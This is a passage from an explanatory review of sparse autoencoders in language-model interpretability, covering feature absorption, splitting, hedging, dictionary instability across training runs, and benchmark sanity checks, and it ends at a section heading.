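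Missing features may not explain all of the error, since some of it seems to remain however many latents an SAE has. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of SAEs of different sizes, and the fit was much better when the formula included a minimum error that no number of latents could remove. With 32 active latents, this minimum is about 20% of the variance, though the exact figure isn't reliable because it is extrapolated far beyond the sizes they trained. They suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise or some structure other than sparse directions. An explanation of the model would have a gap if the SAE lost structure that the model uses, but losing noise would do little harm.

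Researchers who want to change one latent can avoid adding the reconstruction error to their experiment. Instead of replacing x with a new reconstruction, they keep the original activation and add only the change:

x′ = x + (cᵢ′ − cᵢ)dᵢ

Here cᵢ′ is the latent's new value. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend this because otherwise the measured effect includes damage from the SAE's errors as well as the effect of the intended change. But it leaves in the unexplained remainder, which can still influence the output without appearing in the explanation.

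### From small models to GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trace two ideas behind SAEs to the 1990s. Mallat and Zhang used dictionaries with more directions than dimensions in 1993, and Olshausen and Field learned such a dictionary from data in 1996. Several groups applied related methods to language models from 2021 on, and two papers from autumn 2023 made SAEs the main tool of the field.

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small Pythia models, using 5 to 50 million activations. A training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor. They compared SAE latents with standard coordinates, random directions, principal components and the output of independent component analysis (ICA), scoring 150 directions from each with their automated labelling test. ICA looks for directions along which the distribution of the data differs most from a bell curve. Such a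 difference is typical of features that are usually near zero and occasionally large.

In the early layers, SAE latents scored much higher than all the alternatives. By layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the SAE had hardly any advantage. The SAE may be worse in later layers, or the test may work less well there, since it considers only the text that activates a latent and later latents are often easier to understand by their effect on the output. Standard coordinates scored no better than random directions, as we would expect if their axes are mostly arbitrary. In MLP layers, many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but some dictionaries had so many dead latents that there were fewer live latents than neurons.

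Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, first tried to build a model that didn't need decomposing. They forced its neurons to be sparse, in some cases so that only one could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings. They explain this with an example in which a single neuron is either on or off and there are four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron detects one context, the model predicts the next token with certainty in that context but has to guess among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A polysemantic neuron therefore gives better predictions even without superposition.

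They then trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer model, and mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents. The median latent scored 12 on the 0-to-14 scale on which the median neuron scored 0. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share was 98% for strong activations but only 25% for the weakest, so even this carefully chosen latent was less specific when it was weakly active. Replacing the MLP layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions preserved 79% of the loss reduction that the layer provides.

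They also shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't find sensible descriptions for the others. They concluded that the richer latents in the original model reflect something the model learned, not only patterns in the text.

It wasn't clear whether the method would work on large models. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to pictures of it, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. This is good evidence that SAEs find more than surface patterns in wording. The latents they examined in most detail, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, were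 chosen because they were easy to interpret, so they aren't typical.

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, followed in June with their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens. They found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same accuracy. They also reported that many of the passages that activated a latent, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

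The main open collection in use in 2026 is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025. It covers five sizes of the Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. Most of the SAEs have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents, and some residual-stream SAEs have a million. Researchers can choose versions with a target L0 between 10 and 150. The original Gemma Scope remains available for Gemma 2 models. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues say that they have given fundamental SAE research a lower priority and are now more interested in using existing designs to investigate model behaviour than in inventing new ones.

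## How the sparsity objective merges, splits and hides features

An SAE's training loss does not depend on how later layers use the activations, so the dictionary with the lowest loss can differ from the network's own features. The dictionary can combine features that the network uses separately, leave a general feature inactive on some inputs where it applies, or divide one continuous quantity into hundreds of features.

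### Combined features

Suppose a layer represents four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Suppose also that later layers read colour and shape separately. In this example from Apollo Research, an SAE with four latents could have one each for blue, red, square and circle, or one for each object. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but the first needs two active latents per object and the second needs only one, so an L0 penalty favours having one latent per object.

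The L1 penalty also favours combined latents, such as one for blue squares. Suppose the directions for blue, red, square and circle are orthogonal and have length 1. The activation for a blue square is the sum of the blue and square directions, so separate latents for blue and square have coefficients of 1 each, for a total of 2. The sum has length √2, so a single blue-square latent with a decoder direction of length 1 has a coefficient of only about 1.41.

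Two networks could have identical activations at this layer but use them differently. The next layer might read colour and shape separately in one network and have a separate neuron for each of the four objects in the other. An SAE trained on these activations would give the same dictionary for both networks, so it would be wrong about at least one of them. Apollo Research doubts that adjusting the sparsity penalty would help. We could force the SAE to use separate latents for colour and shape, but only if we already knew that the network treated them separately.

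Combined latents take up more of the dictionary as the number of options grows. Three colours and three shapes need six separate latents or nine combined ones, while ten of each need 20 separate latents or 100 combined ones. A larger dictionary therefore gives the SAE more room to combine features.

This is hard to demonstrate experimentally because the experimenter has to know the true features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tried to do so with artificial data. After a commenter worked through the mathematics, one author conceded that the first dataset did not contain the intended features, so the SAE had not really combined anything.

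For language models, the main evidence comes from decomposing the latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, to reconstruct the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 small from 2,304 meta-latents. It used about four meta-latents per direction. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

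These decompositions are informative but incomplete. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. But they explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. A meta-SAE also has a sparsity objective, so the parts it finds are not necessarily the network's features either. GPT-2 may well use a feature for Einstein as a whole, even if that feature's direction overlaps with the one for scientists.

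### Absorption

An SAE can also reduce its loss by switching off a general latent whenever a more specific one is active. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. In their example, the general feature is "starts with S" and the specific one is the word "short", which never occurs without the general one. If these features have orthogonal directions p and q of length 1, the activation for "short" is p + q.

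In the dictionary we would want, a general latent reads and writes along p, a specific latent reads and writes along q, and both are active on "short". With absorption, the general latent reads along p − q and still writes along p, while the specific latent reads along q but writes along p + q. On "short", the general latent's value is now 1 − 1 = 0 and the specific latent's value is 1, so L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the reconstruction is still exactly p + q. On other words that start with S, the general latent is active as before.

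Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption also lowers the L1 penalty. Their proof allows the specific latent's decoder direction to be longer than 1. If we fix that length at 1, the latent's coefficient has to rise to 1.41, but the sum of the coefficients on "short" still falls from 2 to 1.41, as it did for the blue square.

They also trained SAEs with four latents on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned the absorbing solution. Even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's value dropped from 1 to 0.67 on inputs with both.

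"A is for Absorption" looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that list words with their first letters and end with a new word, such as "dog has the first letter:". It trained a linear classifier for each letter on the residual stream at the new word's position, then compared the classifiers with the latents of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs.

In a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases, was 0.81 out of 1. But latent 6510 was inactive on "short", although the model can spell that word and the classifier recognised its first letter. Latent 1085, which responded to variants of the word "short", was active instead.

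The decoder direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the classifier's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 typically was on its own words, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other latent. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its decoder direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect. This is strong evidence that the model used the "starts with S" direction on this word even though latent 6510, which appears to represent it, was inactive.

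Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of open ones. The rate was higher with larger dictionaries and lower L0. They consider their count an underestimate, because it includes a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent has a dominant effect. Their method also does not work after layer 17, where attention has already moved the first-letter information to another position. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, avoids this layer limit by measuring each latent's contribution along the classifier's direction, without ablations.

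First letters are convenient to study because we know the first letter of every word. For a property such as deception, nobody has a complete list of cases to check a latent against. Someone who used a "deception" latent to detect deception could therefore miss the cases that more specific latents had absorbed, and the examples that activate the latent most strongly would not show that any were missing.

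### Splitting

In feature splitting, a latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three latents in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a dictionary's size is doubled, only about a third of the latents in the larger SAE represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts like those in the smaller SAE, but more sparsely.

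Chanin and colleagues measured splitting with the first-letter task. They predicted each letter from the single best latent, then from the best two, and so on, and counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. In one SAE, the letter L had separate latents for lowercase and uppercase. Splits were more common at lower L0.

Splitting does less harm than absorption when the narrower latents are easy to find and cover the same cases between them. But if a "punctuation" latent splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, the dictionary no longer has a latent for punctuation, which may be the feature that the network uses. The general direction survives only as a shared part of the three decoder directions. (Whether general latents return in still larger dictionaries is a separate question.)

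A larger SAE can also keep a general latent that misses some specific cases. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In the SAE with 1,000 latents, Lily and Sue had latents of their own, and the general latent no longer responded to those names. Someone who looked only at the general latent would not know that the model treats Lily as a female name.

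### Hedging

Larger dictionaries make these problems worse, but smaller ones cause a different problem, described in *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025). An SAE with too few latents leaves some features without a latent of their own. If one of these features is correlated with a feature that has a latent, the SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing some of the missing feature into that latent.

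Suppose an SAE has one latent and the data have two features, one general and one specific, along orthogonal directions. The general feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the specific feature on another 10%, and the remaining inputs are zero. If the latent represents only the general feature, the average squared error is 0.1, because it always misses the specific feature. Turning the latent 17 degrees toward the specific feature reduces the error to 0.07. PCA without centring would return the same direction, so an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features for the same reason PCA does.

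If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one acquires a negative component of the other. A stronger L1 penalty can keep features from mixing when they are only weakly positively correlated. It does not help when one feature implies the other, because mixing them does not make the latent active more often.

Chanin and colleagues then looked for hedging in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then trained it and an unmodified copy further on the same text. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a feature that a new latent learned, it should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. By this measure, hedging was strongest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

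In one case, a single latent was added and came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute mainly used to link style sheets. This fits the explanation well, though the measure does not show how much the mixing had affected what a researcher would conclude about the old latent.

### Choosing the wrong L0

An SAE can mix features even if it has enough latents for all of them. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated artificial activations from 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of correlated features. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were correct.

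The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE from the 50 true features and limited it to five active latents, and its error was higher, at 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and the wrong dictionary would look better on such a plot. In a smaller experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the correct dictionary with L0 set slightly too low, at 1.8 instead of 2, and training moved the latents away from the true features.

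Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating the true L0 for a language model from the average similarity between decoder directions, because latents that contain parts of the same features point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and small sets of latents detected labelled concepts best at around the same L0. Many open SAEs have an L0 below 100.

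The figure of 200 is a rough guide. In one layer of Gemma, the similarity stayed low over a wide range of L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to be active too often and others not often enough, so a single best value may not exist. In the first-letter study, latents matched letters best at lower values, with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second. The two studies used different SAE designs and concepts, and the best L0 probably depends on both.

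### Curves cut into pieces

If a network represents a continuous quantity along a curve instead of a single direction, an SAE can approximate the curve with many latents, each active on a short segment. Apollo Research describes a one-dimensional curve in a ten-dimensional space, which an SAE might divide among 500 latents. The network might use only 100 directions for the same curve, dividing most of it more coarsely than the SAE does but dividing it more finely wherever small differences affect the network's output. Most of the SAE's latents would then not match any direction the network uses.

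This happens with token positions in GPT-2 small. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* explains that the input to the model's first layer is the sum of a vector for the token and a learned vector for its position in the text. Apollo Research reports that SAEs trained on this input learn a set of latents for different segments of the curve that the position vectors form.

The L1 penalty favors splitting a feature into small pieces. For example, suppose the activations are points on a circle of radius 1, and the latents' directions are evenly spaced around it. Reconstructing a point exactly from its two nearest directions gives an average L1 penalty of 1.27 with 4 latents, 1.05 with 8 and 1.006 with 24. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs of these three sizes on a circle and found that the extra latents slightly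 reduced the loss. The paper warns that a large SAE might use latents for such small gains instead of learning rarer features.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found similar fragmentation in practice. Reconstructing a curve or surface well took many more latents than the number of dimensions it occupies, and each latent responded to a limited region. The boundaries between regions also depended on the type of SAE. For the days of the week, TopK SAEs tended to divide the space by angle, and SAEs with an L1 penalty along straight lines. The activations were the same, so this difference comes from the SAE design, and the two divisions cannot both reflect how the network divides the days.

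### What the remedies improve

Matryoshka training reduces absorption and splitting. The first group of latents has to reconstruct the activation for "Lily" without the later groups, so a general latent in the first group must still fire on "Lily" even if a later group has a latent specific to that name. Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

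| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | Baseline | About 50% longer |

Matryoshka SAEs have much less absorption, with a loss of two percentage points of variance, but they have more hedging because the first group is in effect a very small SAE. In their hedging study, Chanin and colleagues point out that the two errors partly cancel, because hedging adds some of the specific feature to what a general latent reads and absorption subtracts it. They therefore gave the smaller groups less weight in the loss. With each group weighted at about 75% of the next larger one, the SAE did better on several benchmarks than either a standard or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE. However, two tests of removing a concept, which should have agreed, favoured different weights.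 Chanin and colleagues also showed that a single set of weights can't always balance the errors for every feature.

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) address another weakness, that the latents still overlap and vary between training runs. They trained Matryoshka SAEs in seven rounds. After each round, they kept the latents with the greatest estimated effect on the model's next-token loss and reused those latents' encoder directions in the next round. This left a core of 197 latents, and building new SAEs around this core improved several benchmark scores. In their main results, the core latents did not count toward the sparsity limit, so part of the improvement may come from having more active latents.

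Newer designs rely on much the same tests. *Tree SAE* (2026), which builds a hierarchy into the dictionary, measures absorption and splitting on first letters and treats similar decoder directions as a sign of combined features. This similarity measure would detect "blue square" and "red square", whose directions overlap. But a network can also store related features along overlapping directions, and an SAE that recovered those correctly would get a worse score. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the absorption test from first letters to families of concepts, which better tests whether a remedy works beyond spelling.

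### When a different level of detail is still useful

A dictionary can be useful even if it divides features differently from the network. If an SAE has latents for red squares and red circles, we still learn that the layer contains information about colour and shape, which would be hard to see in the raw vector. We can also estimate how red affects a later layer by considering all the red latents together. Chanin and colleagues similarly point out that some questions call for a single "starts with L" latent, while others call for it to be split into uppercase and lowercase latents. Leask and colleagues recommend training SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

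This works only if the researcher knows which latents belong together. The labels make that easy for red squares and red circles. But latent 1085 appears to represent the word "short", and its label doesn't show that it belongs with the latents for the letter S. Chanin and colleagues discovered its role because they already had a classifier for the letter and could ablate the latent while the model was spelling.

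The standard coordinates also contain everything the layer represents, without any reconstruction error, and a researcher could in principle work out the network's features by studying how later layers use those coordinates. An SAE's advantage is that its parts are usually much easier to describe, but regrouping them into the features the network uses still takes evidence from outside the layer.

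## Whether the learned dictionary is unique and correct

SAE training starts from random numbers, so two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries. If they do, the dictionaries can't both be complete lists of the network's features. But even dictionaries that agree may both be wrong, for example because both SAEs have an L0 that is too low. Repeatability and correctness therefore need separate tests, and researchers can test correctness directly only on data with known features.

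### How much of a dictionary returns in a second run

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Latents have no fixed order, so they paired the latents of the two SAEs to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible. They did this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so 0.7 is far above chance, but it still allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees.

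In Pythia-160M, whose MLP outputs have 768 dimensions, 42% of about 33,000 latents were shared between SAEs. In Llama 3 8B, only 30% of 131,000 were. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

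Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a detection test. Its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations rather than a universal list of the features a model uses.

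Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and looked for a similar decoder direction in each of the other 95 SAEs. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% in at most 5%. After training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents still reappeared in at most 5% of the runs. The average is higher than in the 2025 study, probably because the dictionaries were smaller and the encoder directions did not have to match.

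The unstable latents had less effect on the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing randomly chosen unstable latents from the reconstruction did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

Unstable latents may come from groups of features that share a few dimensions. If many features lie in one plane, two SAEs can both recover the plane but learn different directions within it. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

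In GPT-2, the subspace that contained most of one SAE's unstable directions also contained most of another's. Much of this overlap could be due to chance, because the unstable directions had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, and two unrelated subspaces of that size overlap a lot. A classifier provides better evidence. It was trained on one SAE's decoder directions to recognise unstable latents, and it worked almost as well on other SAEs. The unstable latents therefore occupy a similar region in each SAE, though there may be other causes of instability.

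Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single run which latents would reappear in other runs. They used six statistics, including how often a latent is active and how much worse the reconstruction is without it. Given one stable and one unstable latent from an SAE for Pythia-70m, their classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% when it used only activation frequency. The full classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 it did worse than chance until they rescaled the statistics.

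The best single predictor of a latent's stability was its average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. Matched latents were active on mostly the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so the matches were not just geometric coincidences. But latents that mix the same features also point in similar directions, so some latents in crowded regions could be mixtures that training produces every time.

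### Why the most important latents were the least repeatable

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with different random seeds on ten language models. In seven of the models, the latents with the greatest effect on the model were less likely than others to reappear across runs. They measured each latent's importance by how much the model's loss rose when they set the latent to zero in the reconstruction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones.

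The cause is the huge first principal component that massive activations produce. Let v be a vector of length 1 along this component, and suppose an activation is av. One latent with the decoder direction v can reconstruct it with a coefficient of a. Two other latents can do so just as well, if their directions are

d₁ = 0.5v + 0.87u

d₂ = 0.5v − 0.87u

where u is any vector of length 1 at right angles to v. With a coefficient of a each, they sum to av, because the parts along u cancel. There are infinitely many choices of u, and the angle between v and the two latents can vary too. TopK limits only how many latents are active, so if the limit is 64, a solution with two latents satisfies it as well as a solution with one. Each training run therefore arrives at a different set of latents that jointly reconstruct the component. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles.

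The cancellation also explains why tiles seem so important. Setting the first tile's coefficient to zero leaves a reconstruction of 0.5av − 0.87au, which has a large component along u that the original activation lacked. Because a is huge, this can do severe damage, even though removing both tiles would leave no error along u. To check this, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution perpendicular to v. In four models, this alone caused 88 to 100% of the original rise in loss. The importance scores therefore mostly measured the effect of breaking the cancellation.

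Each dictionary had only 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its live latents. GPT-2's most important latents can therefore be unstable even though its stable latents matter more on the whole. A ranking by importance puts the tiles at the top, but Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of stable and unstable latents, which would contain few tiles.

An L1 penalty favours the single latent, because its coefficient is *a*, whereas the two tiles' coefficients add up to 2*a*. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 6% to 95%, while L0 and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had the same problem as TopK, but SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty did not.

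The result also depends on how the researcher measures importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's activation with another of its typical positive values instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred even without repair, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did.

### How 99.96% of variance explained can hide a 33% error

Suppose the first principal component accounts for a share w₁ of the total variance V. The SAE's average squared error is E = E₁ + E₂, where E₁ is the error along this component and E₂ is the error in all other directions. The usual score is E/V, the unexplained share of the total variance. The variance outside the first component is (1 − w₁)V, so the unexplained share there is E₂/((1 − w₁)V).

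In these SAEs, E₁ was less than 0.3% of the total error, so E₂ is almost equal to E. Dividing the second share by the first then gives

(unexplained share outside the first component) / (unexplained share overall) ≈ 1/(1 − w₁)

In Qwen 2.5 7B, w₁ was 0.99888, so the factor is about 890. The SAE explained 99.96% of the variance and left about 0.037% unexplained, which gives 33% when multiplied by 890.

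Delisle and Tan remedy both problems with a method they call bypass. They subtract the first component from every activation, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the reconstruction. The table compares SAEs trained with and without bypass.

| Model | Variance in first component | Unexplained outside it, before → after | Top 50 latents shared, before → after | All live latents shared, before → after |
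|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 33% → 22% | 6% → 99.5% | 48% → 61% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 14.1% → 13.7% | 5.5% → 73% | 47% → 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 26% → 24% | 39.5% → 94.5% | 66% → 68% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 22.7% → 22.3% | 6% → 92% | 63% → 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69% | 21.7% → 21.5% | 92% → 94.5% | 58% → 61% |

Bypass makes the most important latents repeatable, but not the dictionary as a whole. It also does not remove most of the error outside the first component. The large improvement for Qwen is an exception, and it was useful because it also reduced the damage that the SAE's reconstructions did to the model's predictions by 44%.

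Researchers can correct the ranking of latents in an existing SAE without retraining it, by leaving out every latent whose squared cosine similarity with the first component is at least 0.01. With those latents left out, about as many of the top 50 recurred as with bypass.

The new rankings were also better for steering. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from the top 50 of each ranking and used them to try to change whether a model preferred "is" or "are". In Pythia-1.4B, the success rate was 0% with the original ranking, 32% with the corrected ranking and 37.5% with bypass. In GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B it rose from 0% to less than 10%, and in Gemma 2 2B, which did not have the problem, it stayed at about 65%. The new rankings hardly changed how well small sets of latents detected concepts in any model.

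Published SAEs differ in how much their overall scores understate the error outside the first principal component. For Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Qwen models, the unexplained share was typically about 99 times as large outside that component as overall, but the two were almost equal once Delisle and Tan left out the most extreme activations. For Gemma Scope 2, the typical ratio was about 2. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale every activation before encoding it, and the ratio was close to 1 when measured on the rescaled activations.

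### Tests with known features

An SAE that gives the same dictionary every time could still be wrong, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations. They chose 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 active features with random strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the artificial data. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's decoder direction was close to the feature's direction.

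In the first version of the data, all 3,200 features were equally common. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK found only 3.

In the second version, features appeared in anywhere from about 6% of inputs to 3 in a million, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

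The common features help explain the high score for variance. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times that any feature is active, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing almost every rare feature.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are correlated. But their test is also unusually hard in one way, because its 100 dimensions are close to the minimum, whereas a layer of a real model may have thousands. The formula k log(m/k) from the theory of superposition gives a minimum of about 100 for 20 active features out of 3,200. TopK's success in the first version shows that the activations contained enough information to find the directions, so the other three designs failed for some other reason. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on each activation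 leaves less room for alternative solutions.

An SAE can also learn the right directions but get the coefficients wrong. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified SAE with no biases or L1 penalty, in which each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. They proved that the true feature directions minimise the reconstruction error if overlapping features point partly away from one another in certain regular patterns. Even then, the coefficients are generally wrong when several features are active.

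One of their examples uses three directions at 120 degrees. If the features have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the first latent is 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3, and the other two are zero or less, so the SAE outputs one weak feature instead of three. Because the three directions sum to zero, strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give the same activation. No method could therefore recover the original strengths, and later layers couldn't distinguish the two cases either. An ideal sparse code would still return 0.4 and 0.2, but the simplified SAE returns only 0.3.

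Cui and colleagues also proved that the coefficients become correct and the dictionary becomes unique when features are so rare that two are almost never active at once. They conclude that complete recovery is mathematically impossible at realistic sparsity. This conclusion goes further than their theorem, which assumes a particular arrangement of features and a simpler encoder than most SAEs have. They suggest giving some dimensions more weight in the training loss. In Pythia-160M, this raised the average score of the latents' descriptions by 3.8 percentage points. That gain is modest, and it doesn't show whether the latents are closer to the true features.

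### Trained dictionaries compared with random ones

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested the usual benchmarks indirectly. If high scores show that an SAE has found real features, an SAE with random parts should score much lower. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and restricted some of them in three ways:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns.
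- A frozen encoder keeps its random reading directions, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- A soft-frozen decoder can turn each direction by at most 37 degrees from its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8), while the encoder learns.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, and guessing scores 0.50. The fact-editing test swaps latent values between two words, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer for the language spoken in Paris.

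| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE's latents were also almost as easy to describe as the fully trained SAE's, with an average score of 0.88 compared with 0.90. These small differences are a serious problem for the benchmarks. An SAE with random decoder directions nearly matched the trained one at detecting concepts, so a good score on that test is little evidence that a decoder direction is meaningful. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance.

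Across all the models and layers with repeated runs, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than random ones in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 comparisons of concept detection and 20 of 30 comparisons of fact editing. Completely freezing either part substantially reduced the variance explained.

The soft-frozen SAE, which came closest to the trained one, is also much less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any random starting direction. But a latent can turn partway toward a feature. If it turns 37 degrees, its direction becomes 0.8r + 0.6s, where r is its random starting direction and s is any direction at right angles to r. Its cosine similarity with a feature can then be about 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction in this model. The encoder, which determines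 when the latent is active, is also trained without this restriction.

Korznikov and colleagues criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs in general, and the evidence supports that narrower claim. They also noticed that in one ordinary SAE, most decoder directions were still close to their random starting points after 10% of training, even though the variance explained had almost reached its final value. This may partly explain why SAEs with different seeds learn different dictionaries, and why longer training makes those dictionaries more alike.

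### The argument for a single correct dictionary

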